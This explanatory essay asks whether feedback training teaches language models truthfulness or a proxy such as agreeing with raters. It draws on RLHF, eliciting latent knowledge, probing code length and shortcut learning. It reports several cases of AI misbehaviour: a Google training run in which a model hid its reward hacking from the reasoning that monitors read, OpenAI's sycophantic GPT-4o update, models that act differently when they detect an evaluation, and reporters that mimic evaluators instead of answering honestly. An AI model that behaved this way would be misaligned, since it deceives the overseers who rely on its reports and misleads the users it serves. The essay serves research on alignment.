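# Forecasting whether alignment training teaches the intended concept or a correlated proxy

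## What can feedback teach besides the intended concept?

In alignment training, developers use feedback to move a language model towards behaviour they want, such as answering truthfully. The feedback consists of examples, which can fit more than one rule. If raters approve of true answers and also believe them, a model that learns to please the raters gets the same ratings as one that learns to be truthful. The two models' answers differ later, on questions that the raters get wrong. Researchers have begun to ask whether developers could predict which rule a model will adopt from measurements taken before training.

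### How feedback reaches a model

A language model begins with pretraining, in which developers train a large neural network to predict text from an enormous collection. The network learns a good deal about the world this way, and about what people say and believe about it. In fine-tuning, the developers then continue the training on a smaller, targeted data set. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) describes this sequence as the standard recipe in language processing.

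Feedback data are the ratings, comparisons or labels, from people or from other models, that developers use to train a model towards wanted behaviour. In a common format a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then often train a second network, the reward model, to predict such choices, so that it can score far more answers than any group of raters could read. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual form. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and its training adjusts the numbers so that they match the raters' choices under the formula

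P(rater prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

An answer that scores one point above another should therefore be preferred about 73% of the time. In the last step, the developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for changing too much from its original version.

The formula has no term for truth. The reward model learns from which answers won, so anything that helps an answer win can raise its score. Shapira and colleagues point out that if raters prefer answers that match the premise of the question, the reward model can learn an "agreement is good" heuristic, which the last step of training may then amplify.

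### Six questions and three rules

The intended concept is the property developers want the model to learn from the feedback, which here is truthfulness. A proxy is a different property that matches the intended concept on most or all of the training data but differs elsewhere. Suppose a rater labels six yes-or-no questions with the answer the model should give. This example uses rough guesses about what most people believe.

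| Training question | True answer | What most people believe | What this rater believes | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris the capital of France? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the Sun orbit the Earth? | No | No | No | No |
| Is 17 a prime number? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do spiders have six legs? | No | No | No | No |
| Is the Pacific larger than the Atlantic? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
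| Is a whale a fish? | No | No | No | No |

A model could match all of a rater's labels by saying what is true, by saying what most people believe, or by agreeing with the rater. Even though the labels contain no mistakes, they give no reason to prefer one of these rules to another. If the rater grew up on a cattle farm, doubts the Moon landings and believes a common myth about the brain, the rules would give different answers to new questions on those topics.

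| New question | Say what is true | Say what people believe | Agree with the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people use only a tenth of their brains? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the colour red enrage bulls? | No | Yes | No |
| Did astronauts land on the Moon in 1969? | Yes | Yes | No |

Since each answer is yes or no, no single question can separate all three rules. The bull and the Moon landing do it together. Anyone who wants to find out what a model has learned thus has to decide beforehand which proxies to test for, and then find questions on which each of them fails. (Theorists draw a similar line between a direct translator, which answers with what the model itself represents as true, and a human simulator, which answers with what a human evaluator would judge to be true.)

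Adding some of the new questions to the training data gives evidence against the popular-belief proxy, but not against "agree with the rater". This rater would label the bull question "No", which contradicts the popular answer. But the rater would also honestly label the Moon landing "No", and because that label matches the rater's mistaken belief, it counts in favour of "agree with the rater". Evidence against that proxy has to come from somewhere other than the rater's opinion, such as a reference work or a second rater with different mistaken beliefs.

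### Why a few counterexamples may not settle it

A neural network can learn a proxy even when some of its training examples contradict it. McCoy and colleagues reported such a case in 2019, and Lovering and colleagues used it as the starting point for their experiments. BERT, a pretrained language model, was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. Among the training pairs in which the two sentences shared their words, 90% were labeled "entailment" and 10% were not. The fine-tuned model still took "the lawyer followed the judge" to imply "the judge followed the lawyer", because every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first.

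Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit the training data equally well. In the BERT case, this bias was strong enough to favour a rule that fitted the data somewhat worse.

A lack of information does not explain BERT's failure. Other researchers had recovered who did what to whom from its internal representations with over 90% accuracy. They used a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to test whether a feature can be read from them. Probing has its critics, as *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) notes, and the BERT case shows one reason for caution. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether fine-tuning will use it.

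Two further properties might be informative here. Extractability is how little data and effort it takes to learn to detect a feature, starting from the pretrained model. In an example from Lovering and colleagues, a classifier may reach high accuracy at detecting both that "dog" occurs in a sentence and that "dog" is the subject of the verb "run", but it will learn the first much sooner. They measure the difference by code length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who has the model's representations. Slightly earlier, *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reported that when several features all predict the label, networks may favour the one most decodable before any training, and suggested examining untrained networks as a low-effort way to predict which features they might use.

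Salience is how prominent a concept is inside a model. A model can arrive at a highly salient concept even when the labels are weak, ambiguous or absent. The labels on the six training questions are ambiguous, so a model trained on them should end up answering "No" about the brain if truth is the more salient concept, and "Yes" if popular belief is. A concept that is quick to learn need not be salient, since a model could learn it quickly from clean labels but learn a different concept when the labels fit both. Researchers have no agreed measure of salience.

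### How closely real feedback resembles the table

The example was built so that the rules tie exactly. Actual preference data are noisier, but they still reward both truth and agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 23 features to describe pairs of answers from a set of human comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic, then fitted a regression to see which features predicted the raters' choices. Other things being equal, raters tended to prefer truthful answers, and they also tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs and preferences. This match was consistently among the most predictive features. The regression predicted the preferred answer in 71.3% of held-out comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data, which suggests that the features captured most of what a reward model could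 learn from the comparisons.

Here the user's belief replaces the rater's, though the user and the rater are often the same person. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the answer they would have wanted if they had written the request themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, the voters are the users.

More recent counts suggest that the pull towards agreement is modest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an automated grader to score how far each answer validated the user's claim. In Anthropic's data, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more validating one exceeded the share in which it was the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. In all three datasets, the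 two answers most often validated the claim equally.

The kind of claim on which the gap appears matters more for the choice between rules than the gap's average size. On valid factual claims, where agreeing is correct, the gap was 14.5 points in Anthropic's data and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. These comparisons resemble the rows of the first table, since truth and agreement both predict the winner. On invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured it, by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues infer that a data set with many valid claims may reward validation for the right reason and still teach a model a broader link between agreement and reward. This seems right, but the evidence is counts of what raters preferred, which cannot show which rule a given model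 would learn from the data.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Sometimes the training signal directly rewards the proxy. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to catch misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to require. The developers wanted the model to do this less, but mentioning it less in the reasoning would also lower the penalty.

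Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run with a penalty on the model's reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, which Google measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

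If the telltale features track the number of shortcuts, these numbers imply roughly 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model never mentioned rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned at all fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who watched only the vocabulary of the reasoning would have thought the model was improving a lot while it was getting worse.

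This case is easy to forecast. A developer who knew that the penalty covered the reasoning could have predicted the outcome without examining the model, because training directly rewarded silence. In the six-question example, agreement isn't rewarded as such but coincides with truth in every row, so a forecaster can't tell from the reward which one the model will learn and needs to know something about the model.

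### What a forecast would be

A forecast here is a probability, stated before the training run, that the model will follow the intended concept in cases where that concept and a named proxy disagree. In the example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that the fine-tuned model will give the true answer to more than half of 500 questions on which the truth and this rater's belief differ. The forecaster has to fix the proxy, the questions and the threshold in advance, or people could dispute the result afterwards. Each proxy needs its own probability, because a model might be very likely to choose truth over popular belief but much less likely to choose it over the rater's opinion.

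Forecasting whether training teaches the intended concept or a proxy is different from predicting how well the model will do on held-out data that resembles the training data. A truthful model and a flattering one would both score perfectly on more questions like the first six.

Developers can also wait and audit the finished model, which they must do anyway because only its behaviour can show whether a forecast was right. But a forecast comes while the data can still be changed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking and reweighting preference data before training, so that the pull towards agreement does not concentrate in the cases that call for correction. A forecast would help a developer decide whether that work is worth doing and which proxy to collect counterexamples against.

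Audits also miss problems. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). Futurism adds that the company had passed over warnings from its own expert testers. If OpenAI had written down a probability of sycophancy when it added the new signal, those warnings might have carried more weight, though that is speculation.

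A more lasting difficulty is that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Measurements taken before the alignment run have some protection against this, because the feedback has not yet shaped the model. Evidence collected later can be incomplete. By the end of the Google run, for example, the written reasoning that an auditor would have consulted left out more than a third of the shortcuts.

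## Why does perfect feedback not guarantee an honest model?

The rater in the six-question example made no mistakes, but the labels still fitted three different rules. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this difficulty for models with knowledge that people cannot check. The problem, usually shortened to ELK, is how to train a model to report that knowledge even when its trainers could not tell a false report from a true one.

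### A diamond and a camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, receives a camera's view of the room and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that seem to leave the diamond in place. But many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake would produce an equally reassuring video. The predictor presumably represents the swap somewhere, since it has to compute the consequences of the plan to predict the video accurately.

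The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on easy scenarios, where people can see exactly what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard ones. Training could produce a direct translator, which looks up what the predictor represents about the diamond, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

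In the easy scenarios the person's conclusion is always right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers differ only when a plan would fool the person, and the developers leave those scenarios out because nobody could label them reliably. If some get in anyway, training favors the human simulator. When a fake fools a rater into labeling the diamond as safe, the human simulator predicts the mistake and matches the label, while the direct translator answers correctly and loses points.

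To get better data, Christiano and colleagues considered having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other raters, and then label what really happened. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9, an observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong. Training on the operator's label then penalizes a reporter that simulates this observer. But it doesn't rule out a better-informed proxy, a reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred. That reporter would match the labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

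The three researchers reached these conclusions while looking for training strategies that work even in the worst case, so they rejected a strategy as soon as they could describe one plausible case in which it failed. Their counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, but they are little evidence of how often it would.

### The weather reporter

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the problem using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have nodes for chance events, an agent's decisions and its reward, and arrows that show what influences what. An arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it decides.

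In the main example, an AI system receives a report with three measurements, M1, M2 and M3 (temperature, rainfall and wind speed), and a question Q about the weather. It chooses an answer D and earns a reward U. Sunshine, Y, influences the measurements but is latent, meaning that neither the system nor its developers observe it directly. The diagram therefore has arrows from Y to the measurements and from the measurements to D, but none from Y to D. It also has no arrow from Y to U, because the developers cannot make the reward depend directly on something they do not observe. The system may still be much better than the developers at inferring sunshine from the same report.

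The diagram also helps to separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the value that the agent itself considers most probable:

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | observations) for every other value y′,

where Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy, and who repeats one of their rare mistakes, is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the answer. This is good news for developers, who can check answers but usually cannot see beliefs. Where they can check, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones.

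Economists and statisticians have long known how to reward honest reports. Under some scoring rules, for example, forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they actually believe. These methods need someone to score the report, but the goal of ELK is a model that also answers honestly after training, when no reward depends on the answer.

### What the theorem assumes and how the proof works

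Friedl and colleagues represent the rater as an evaluator E, which forms a best guess about Y and rewards the agent for matching it. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator. This is the same idea as the human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be human.

The theorem concerns what they call distributions, which are whole settings rather than single questions, such as reports from hotter countries or reports from a station with a jammed wind gauge. It has four conditions:

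- The training objective rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in any of the training settings.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in at least one setting outside training.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training settings, meaning agents whose answers earn the highest expected reward in every one of them.

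Under these conditions, the strategy may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

Here, the evaluator makes a "mistake" if, given what the agent observes, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. An evaluator who accidentally mislabels one sunny day in ten makes no mistake in this sense, because "sunny" is still the best guess about both the weather and the label.

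An extension of the weather example illustrates the proof. Suppose the evaluator judges sunshine by temperature alone, and warm days at all the training stations are sunny. At a new station, the thermometer hangs above a heating vent, and only the agent knows this.

1. Define two rewards. The truth reward pays 1 for the answer that is most probably true given what the agent observes. The agreement reward pays 1 for matching the evaluator.
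2. At the training stations the most probable truth and the most probable verdict are always the same. Any way of answering that is best for one reward is therefore best for the other, and more data from these stations cannot separate them.
3. Consider an agent that earns as much agreement reward as possible at every station, including new ones. By step 2 it also earns the highest truth reward at the training stations, so it is robustly capable there.
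4. Since the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may output this one.
5. On a wet day at the new station, the thermometer reads warm and the evaluator believes the sun is out. The agent can tell from the rainfall that it probably isn't, and answers "sunny" anyway.

The agent in step 5 has lost none of its skill, and uses it to predict the evaluator. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

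The result assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes, and that every question asks for the value of one variable. A real model may have no internal concept that corresponds to "sunshine", which would make an honest answer hard even to define. These simplifying assumptions mostly make honesty easier to achieve, so dropping them would be unlikely to help the developers.

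A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict the mistakes, then every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one reward in which the best answers depend on the state of the world and the agent's answer affects its reward only directly. The conclusion is much stronger because it rules out honest agents entirely, but it applies only to agents that earn the maximum possible reward, and trained networks often earn less. BERT, for example, learned a rule that contradicted some of its training labels, so a few predictable errors by raters don't necessarily determine what a network learns.

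### What indifference leaves open

The first theorem depends mainly on its indifference condition. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, the training algorithm may output either. The theorem therefore rules out certainty about which agent training will produce, but it doesn't give a probability for either. It would hold whether training produced the simulator in one run out of a million or in almost every run.

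According to the paper's abstract, the result covers any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. The formal statement is narrower, because a strategy can depend only on behaviour without being indifferent. For example, developers usually train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the error. Even with feedback only on answers, this process might reach the direct translator every time because of how the network was initialised. Whether it does depends on its inductive bias, so a forecast needs evidence about that bias.

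Christiano and colleagues considered whether the direct translator might be simpler to learn than the human simulator. A human simulator needs a complete model of how a person reasons, while a direct translator only needs to find where the predictor represents each human concept. This favours the honest model as long as the predictor is small. But as the predictor grows, translation may become more complex, while simulating a person does not. For example, if the predictor represents a room as atoms, working out how many people are in it could require a complex translation. They thought a penalty on computation time was more promising, because the direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. They could not rule out that a clever data set would make this advantage decisive.

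In an earlier post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano worried that a model that already has to predict people could reuse that machinery to predict its raters, but might have to build new machinery to express its own knowledge in words. This worry seems especially relevant to language models, because pretraining on human text gives them a lot of practice at predicting people.

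### Would honesty carry over to questions nobody can check?

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano proposed an experiment that he thought could help answer this question. It starts with a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), that can predict both English and French text. The trainers know no French. They can check the model's answers about grammar with a textbook and its answers about word meanings with a dictionary, but they cannot check its answers about a sentence's tone. The model must have some information about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. The trainers would fine-tune the model on questions about grammar and word meanings, and bilingual speakers would then grade its answers about tone.

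Christiano guessed that this simple version would fail. He thought it would be much more likely to succeed if the trainers also rewarded plausible answers about tone. Someone who speaks no French can still see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" does not answer a question about whether the author is angry or sad. The trainers could also compare the claimed tone with the literal meaning, or ask about the same construction in several contexts.

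| | Grammar | Word meanings | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | To be tested |

The case for optimism is that bluffing gets harder as trainers add checks, because each check rules out many ways of answering badly. A model that invents tones has to keep them consistent with the grammar, the vocabulary and its answers about other sentences. To do that, it must understand what people mean by tone, which is much of what it needs to answer honestly. Since the trainers have already made it answer accurately on the other topics, telling the truth on every topic may be the easiest thing left for it to learn. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

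Jonathan Uesato disagreed in comments collected on the forum LessWrong under *All of Jonathan Uesato's Comments + Replies*, and put a rough probability of more than 80% on a negative result. Developers who optimise for answers that look right have tended to get some that look right but are wrong. Christiano pictured only a few isolated ways of answering that would pass the checks, including honesty. Uesato expected a continuum of models that pass every check, from completely honest ones to coherent ones that are often inaccurate. On this view, honesty stays "woefully underdefined" however many checks are added, and the remaining errors are harder to spot. A consistency check determines an answer only if people know how to derive it from other answers they can trust, and Uesato thought they rarely do.

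Christiano replied that nobody had seriously tried. Earlier failures involved careless raters who had not, for instance, asked several questions about the same text and compared the answers. Uesato agreed but still counted the many failed half-hearted attempts as evidence. That seems fair, but the evidence seems weak because we can learn little from those attempts about what thorough checks would do.

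Uesato has the stronger argument that checks cannot exclude every dishonest model. Christiano and colleagues conceded something similar later that year in the ELK report, where they described a dishonest reporter that also works to make its answers look consistent. Christiano could still be right, because his hope only requires such a reporter to be harder to learn than an honest one. Neither he nor Uesato had measured that difficulty.

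Their two probabilities are closer than they look. Both expected the simple version to fail, and Uesato added that the 80% depended heavily on what counts as a positive result. Another commenter imagined a model that gives coherent but wrong answers 17% of the time when trained only for coherence, and 10% when trained on correct answers about tone. Christiano would tentatively have called that a negative result, but someone else could reasonably call it a partial success. Christiano and Uesato also disagreed less about AI's prospects than one would expect from those numbers. Christiano expected that models telling people what they want to hear would eventually become a severe problem, though not with GPT-3. Uesato was more hopeful that AI assistance would let people check most of the important questions.

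Even a clear success with French could mislead forecasters. Christiano's biggest concern was that pretraining text contains something very close to honest answers about French and little convincing bluffing about it, which may make honesty unusually easy to learn. He suggested a later test with a model that plays a game such as StarCraft but wasn't trained on any text about it. If honesty carried over for French but not for the game, forecasters would need a separate, lower probability for subjects that nobody has written about accurately.

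## Does the ease of reading a feature predict whether training will use it?

Christiano hoped that an honest reporter would be easier to learn than a dishonest one. To base a forecast on such a difference, a developer would have to measure it before training. Lovering and colleagues tried this with much simpler features and found that models needed fewer counterexamples to learn the intended feature when its code length was short relative to the proxy's. Later experiments mostly support the idea that easily available features have an advantage, but in some of them an easily read feature had little effect on the model's behavior.

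### Code length, step by step

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) explains code length with an example. Alice and Bob both have a model's internal representations of a set of sentences, but only Alice has the labels, which might record whether each sentence mentions a dog. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a classifier, each yes-or-no label takes one bit. If Alice and Bob share a classifier that predicts labels from the representations, a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave that label. A label given a probability of 90% takes 0.15 bits, and one given 1% takes 6.6 bits.

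Alice and Bob have no such classifier at the start, so they build one as they go. This procedure is the online code:

1. Alice sends a small first block of labels at full price.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same classifier, with the same random seed, on the labels that Bob now has. They end up with identical classifiers, so Alice never has to send hers.
3. Alice uses the classifier's predictions to send the next block more cheaply.
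4. They retrain on all the labels so far, and repeat until Bob has the whole set.

The code length is the total cost:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and K is the number of values a label can take. The term pᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability that the classifier trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels in the next block. The table shows this calculation for two features and 80 yes-or-no labels, using invented probabilities.

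| Block | Labels | Easy feature: probability of each correct label | Cost in bits | Hard feature: probability of each correct label | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | No classifier yet | 10.0 | No classifier yet | 10.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 6.1 |
| Total | 80 | | 12.7 | | 36.4 |

When a classifier learns slowly, the labels in the early blocks take more bits to encode, so the hard feature needs almost three times as many bits as the easy one, even if both classifiers end up equally accurate.

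Accuracy can even be higher for the feature that is harder to read. Voita and Titov trained classifiers on the lowest layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict each word's part of speech. The classifiers reached 93.7% accuracy on the real tags and 96.3% on nonsense tags, which gave each word an arbitrary part of speech. But the nonsense tags took 302,000 bits to send, compared with 173,000 for the real ones.

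### Two features that predict the same label

Lovering and colleagues test pairs of features. The target feature, t, always determines the correct label, so it represents the intended concept. The spurious feature, s, is the proxy. In one test, the model has to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical because "ever" falls within the scope of "no". "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is ungrammatical because "ever" falls outside the scope of "not". A model could learn this rule, or it could just look for a negative word. The second sentence is a counterexample to the proxy because it contains a negative word but is ungrammatical.

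The counterexample rate is the share of the training data made up of such cases:

counterexample rate = (examples where s holds without t) / (all training examples)

The counterexample rate is a share of the whole training set, so it was much lower than 10% in the earlier BERT case. There, 10% of the pairs whose sentences shared their words were counterexamples, but such pairs were rare. Based on counts in Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, they made up about 9,300 of the roughly 430,000 pairs in the training set, MNLI. Counterexamples were therefore only about 0.2% of all pairs, which makes BERT's failure to learn from them less surprising than the 10% suggests.

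Lovering and colleagues expected that the higher the ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t), the fewer counterexamples a model would need before it adopted the target. Here MDL is code length, s is the proxy and t is the target, so a ratio above 1 means that the target is easier to extract than the proxy. If the easy feature in the table were the proxy and the hard one the target, the ratio would be 12.7/36.4, or 0.35.

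They first tested this on a small network without pretraining, using 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The proxy was always the presence of the number 2.

| Target | Code length of target (thousands of bits) | MDL(s)/MDL(t) |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | About 1.3 |
| It begins with the same number twice | 176 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 242 | 0.001 |
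| The first number equals the last | 398 | 0.001 |

When the target was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors at a counterexample rate of 0.001, or about 200 sequences. With the harder targets, it kept relying on the 2 until counterexamples were common. When the target was whether the first number equaled the last, it failed even with a large share of counterexamples.

The result is stark but coarse. The ratios drop from 1.3 to 0.002 with nothing in between, so the test can't show what a moderate disadvantage would do. Two of the code lengths also exceed the 200,000 bits needed to send every label uncompressed. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Classifiers trained on the small early blocks made confident mistakes, which add many bits to the code length.

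### Twenty contests in grammar

The main experiment used pretrained models and a wider range of ratios. Lovering and colleagues paired three rules of English grammar with proxies such as sentence length, tense, or the presence of certain words, which gave 20 pairs of features. For each pair, they fine-tuned every model on about 2,000 sentences at seven counterexample rates from 0 to 50%, with three random seeds. They recorded the lowest rate at which the model became almost perfect, with an F-score (a combined measure of false positives and missed cases) above 0.99.

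If the hypothesis is right, pairs with a higher ratio should need a lower rate. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that ranking the pairs by ratio exactly reversed their ranking by rate, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

| Model | Rank correlation between the ratio and the counterexample rate needed |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 |
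| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

All five correlations have the expected sign. The LSTM, an older type of network, could learn only 11 of the 20 targets even without a competing proxy, so its correlation is hard to interpret. GPT-2 has the weakest correlation of the five. Its result matters more than the LSTM's because GPT-2 is the most similar of these models to today's chat models, which also generate text one word at a time. A second measure of extractability, based on the validation loss during training, gave −0.56 for GPT-2. It also gave a much stronger correlation for T5 (−0.81) than for BERT (−0.64), so it would be unwise to put much weight on the ranking of the models.

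For pairs with high ratios, T5 learned the target without any counterexamples. This is the most encouraging result for forecasters, because the training data in these runs fitted both rules equally well, as the six questions about Paris and spiders did, and the ratio was still a good predictor of which one the model would learn.

The ratio may not always be necessary. For RoBERTa, the correlation was −0.74 for the ratio and −0.73 for the proxy's code length alone. A forecaster with a limited budget might therefore learn a good deal by measuring only how easy the proxy is to read, though comparing both features worked better in most of the models.

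### How far the grammar result reaches

The models date from 2018 to 2020 and are tiny by current standards, and every task was a judgement about grammar. Lovering and colleagues generated the sentences from templates and chose the proxy themselves, whereas real feedback may fit proxies that nobody has thought of.

The measurement also takes more training than the word "probe" suggests. Voita and Titov trained small classifiers on frozen representations, whereas Lovering and colleagues let the whole model change while they measured code length, so each measurement was a series of fine-tuning runs on a single feature. In effect, they found that if a model learns one feature faster than another when each is taught separately, it also tends to rely on that feature when the labels fit both. That is useful to know, but less surprising than a forecast from a model that hadn't been fine-tuned would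 be.

To measure the target's code length in English, they trained the model to distinguish sentences with both features from sentences with only the proxy. This requires labeled counterexamples, which ambiguous feedback lacks. They could generate as many as they liked for grammar, but for truthfulness someone would have to label questions that the raters get wrong.

A rank correlation also only ranks pairs of features. A developer can't use it to work out that a ratio of 0.8 and a counterexample rate of 1% give, say, a 60% chance of learning the target. To get probabilities, someone would have to fit a curve to many past contests and check it on new ones, and 20 pairs from three grammatical rules are little data for that.

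Lovering and colleagues didn't change a feature's extractability to see whether the model's reliance on it also changed, and they say they have not shown a causal link. Something else about a feature, such as how often it occurs in the pretraining text, might make it both easy to extract and likely to be used by the model.

### Can an easy feature beat a more accurate one?

Experiments with images provide some of the missing causal evidence. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They generated data from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and the shortcut did so at most that often. They could make the shortcut more available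 by scaling up its contribution to the input.

When the shortcut and the other feature were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the shortcut. With enough amplification, they did so even when the shortcut was less predictive. Deeper networks showed a stronger bias. Networks also favoured the larger shape in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. In photographs of birds, a network relied less on the background after Hermann and colleagues removed patches of it or took out its colour. Because they changed availability directly, this result is better evidence than a correlation would be that availability affects what a network relies on.

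They also worked out how the two properties trade off in a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common nonlinear unit. In their approximation the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

a × μ,

where a is the feature's scale in the input and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The weaker feature should therefore dominate once its scale is more than about 1.24 times the stronger one's. I would not lean on that figure, if it were mine to use in a forecast; the derivation involves several simplifications, and the experiments at 85% used a factor of 64.

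Availability also depends on the fine-tuning data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies this with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how fast a network learns different patterns. It proves that a linear network learns a pattern faster when a larger cluster of training examples shares it. If 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear in front of water, the imbalance itself makes the background quicker to learn. A developer who measured extractability on a separate, balanced data set would miss this effect and might underestimate how available the proxy is.

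Their formula for the trained network shows that the effect can persist beyond early training. In a simple case, the weight on a cluster's pattern is π / (v + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters. With a variance of 1, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so cluster size matters much less. Preference data are varied, which suggests that the high-variance case is the relevant one, although a linear network is much simpler than a language model.

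### Features that are easy to read but unused

Mendelson and Belinkov compared how easily features could be extracted from fine-tuned BERT models with and without debiasing, which is training that discourages reliance on a known proxy. They measured this by compression, which is the length of the labels under a uniform code divided by their code length when a probe predicts them from the model's representations. Higher compression means that a feature is easier to extract.

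For the word-overlap proxy on MNLI, compression was 1.9 in the pretrained model, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 4.9 in one of the most successfully debiased models. Yet the debiased model was right on 74% of the sentence pairs designed to defeat the proxy, compared with 39% for the ordinarily fine-tuned model. Across seven combinations of proxy and data set, the proxy tended to be more extractable in models that relied on it less. The only exception was the negative-word proxy on MNLI.

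Mendelson and Belinkov's result means that an auditor who finds a highly extractable proxy in a finished model can't conclude that the model relies on it. The result doesn't refute Lovering and colleagues, who compared the proxy's extractability with the target's before fine-tuning. Mendelson and Belinkov didn't measure how extractable the target had become, so the ratio between the two could have moved in either direction.

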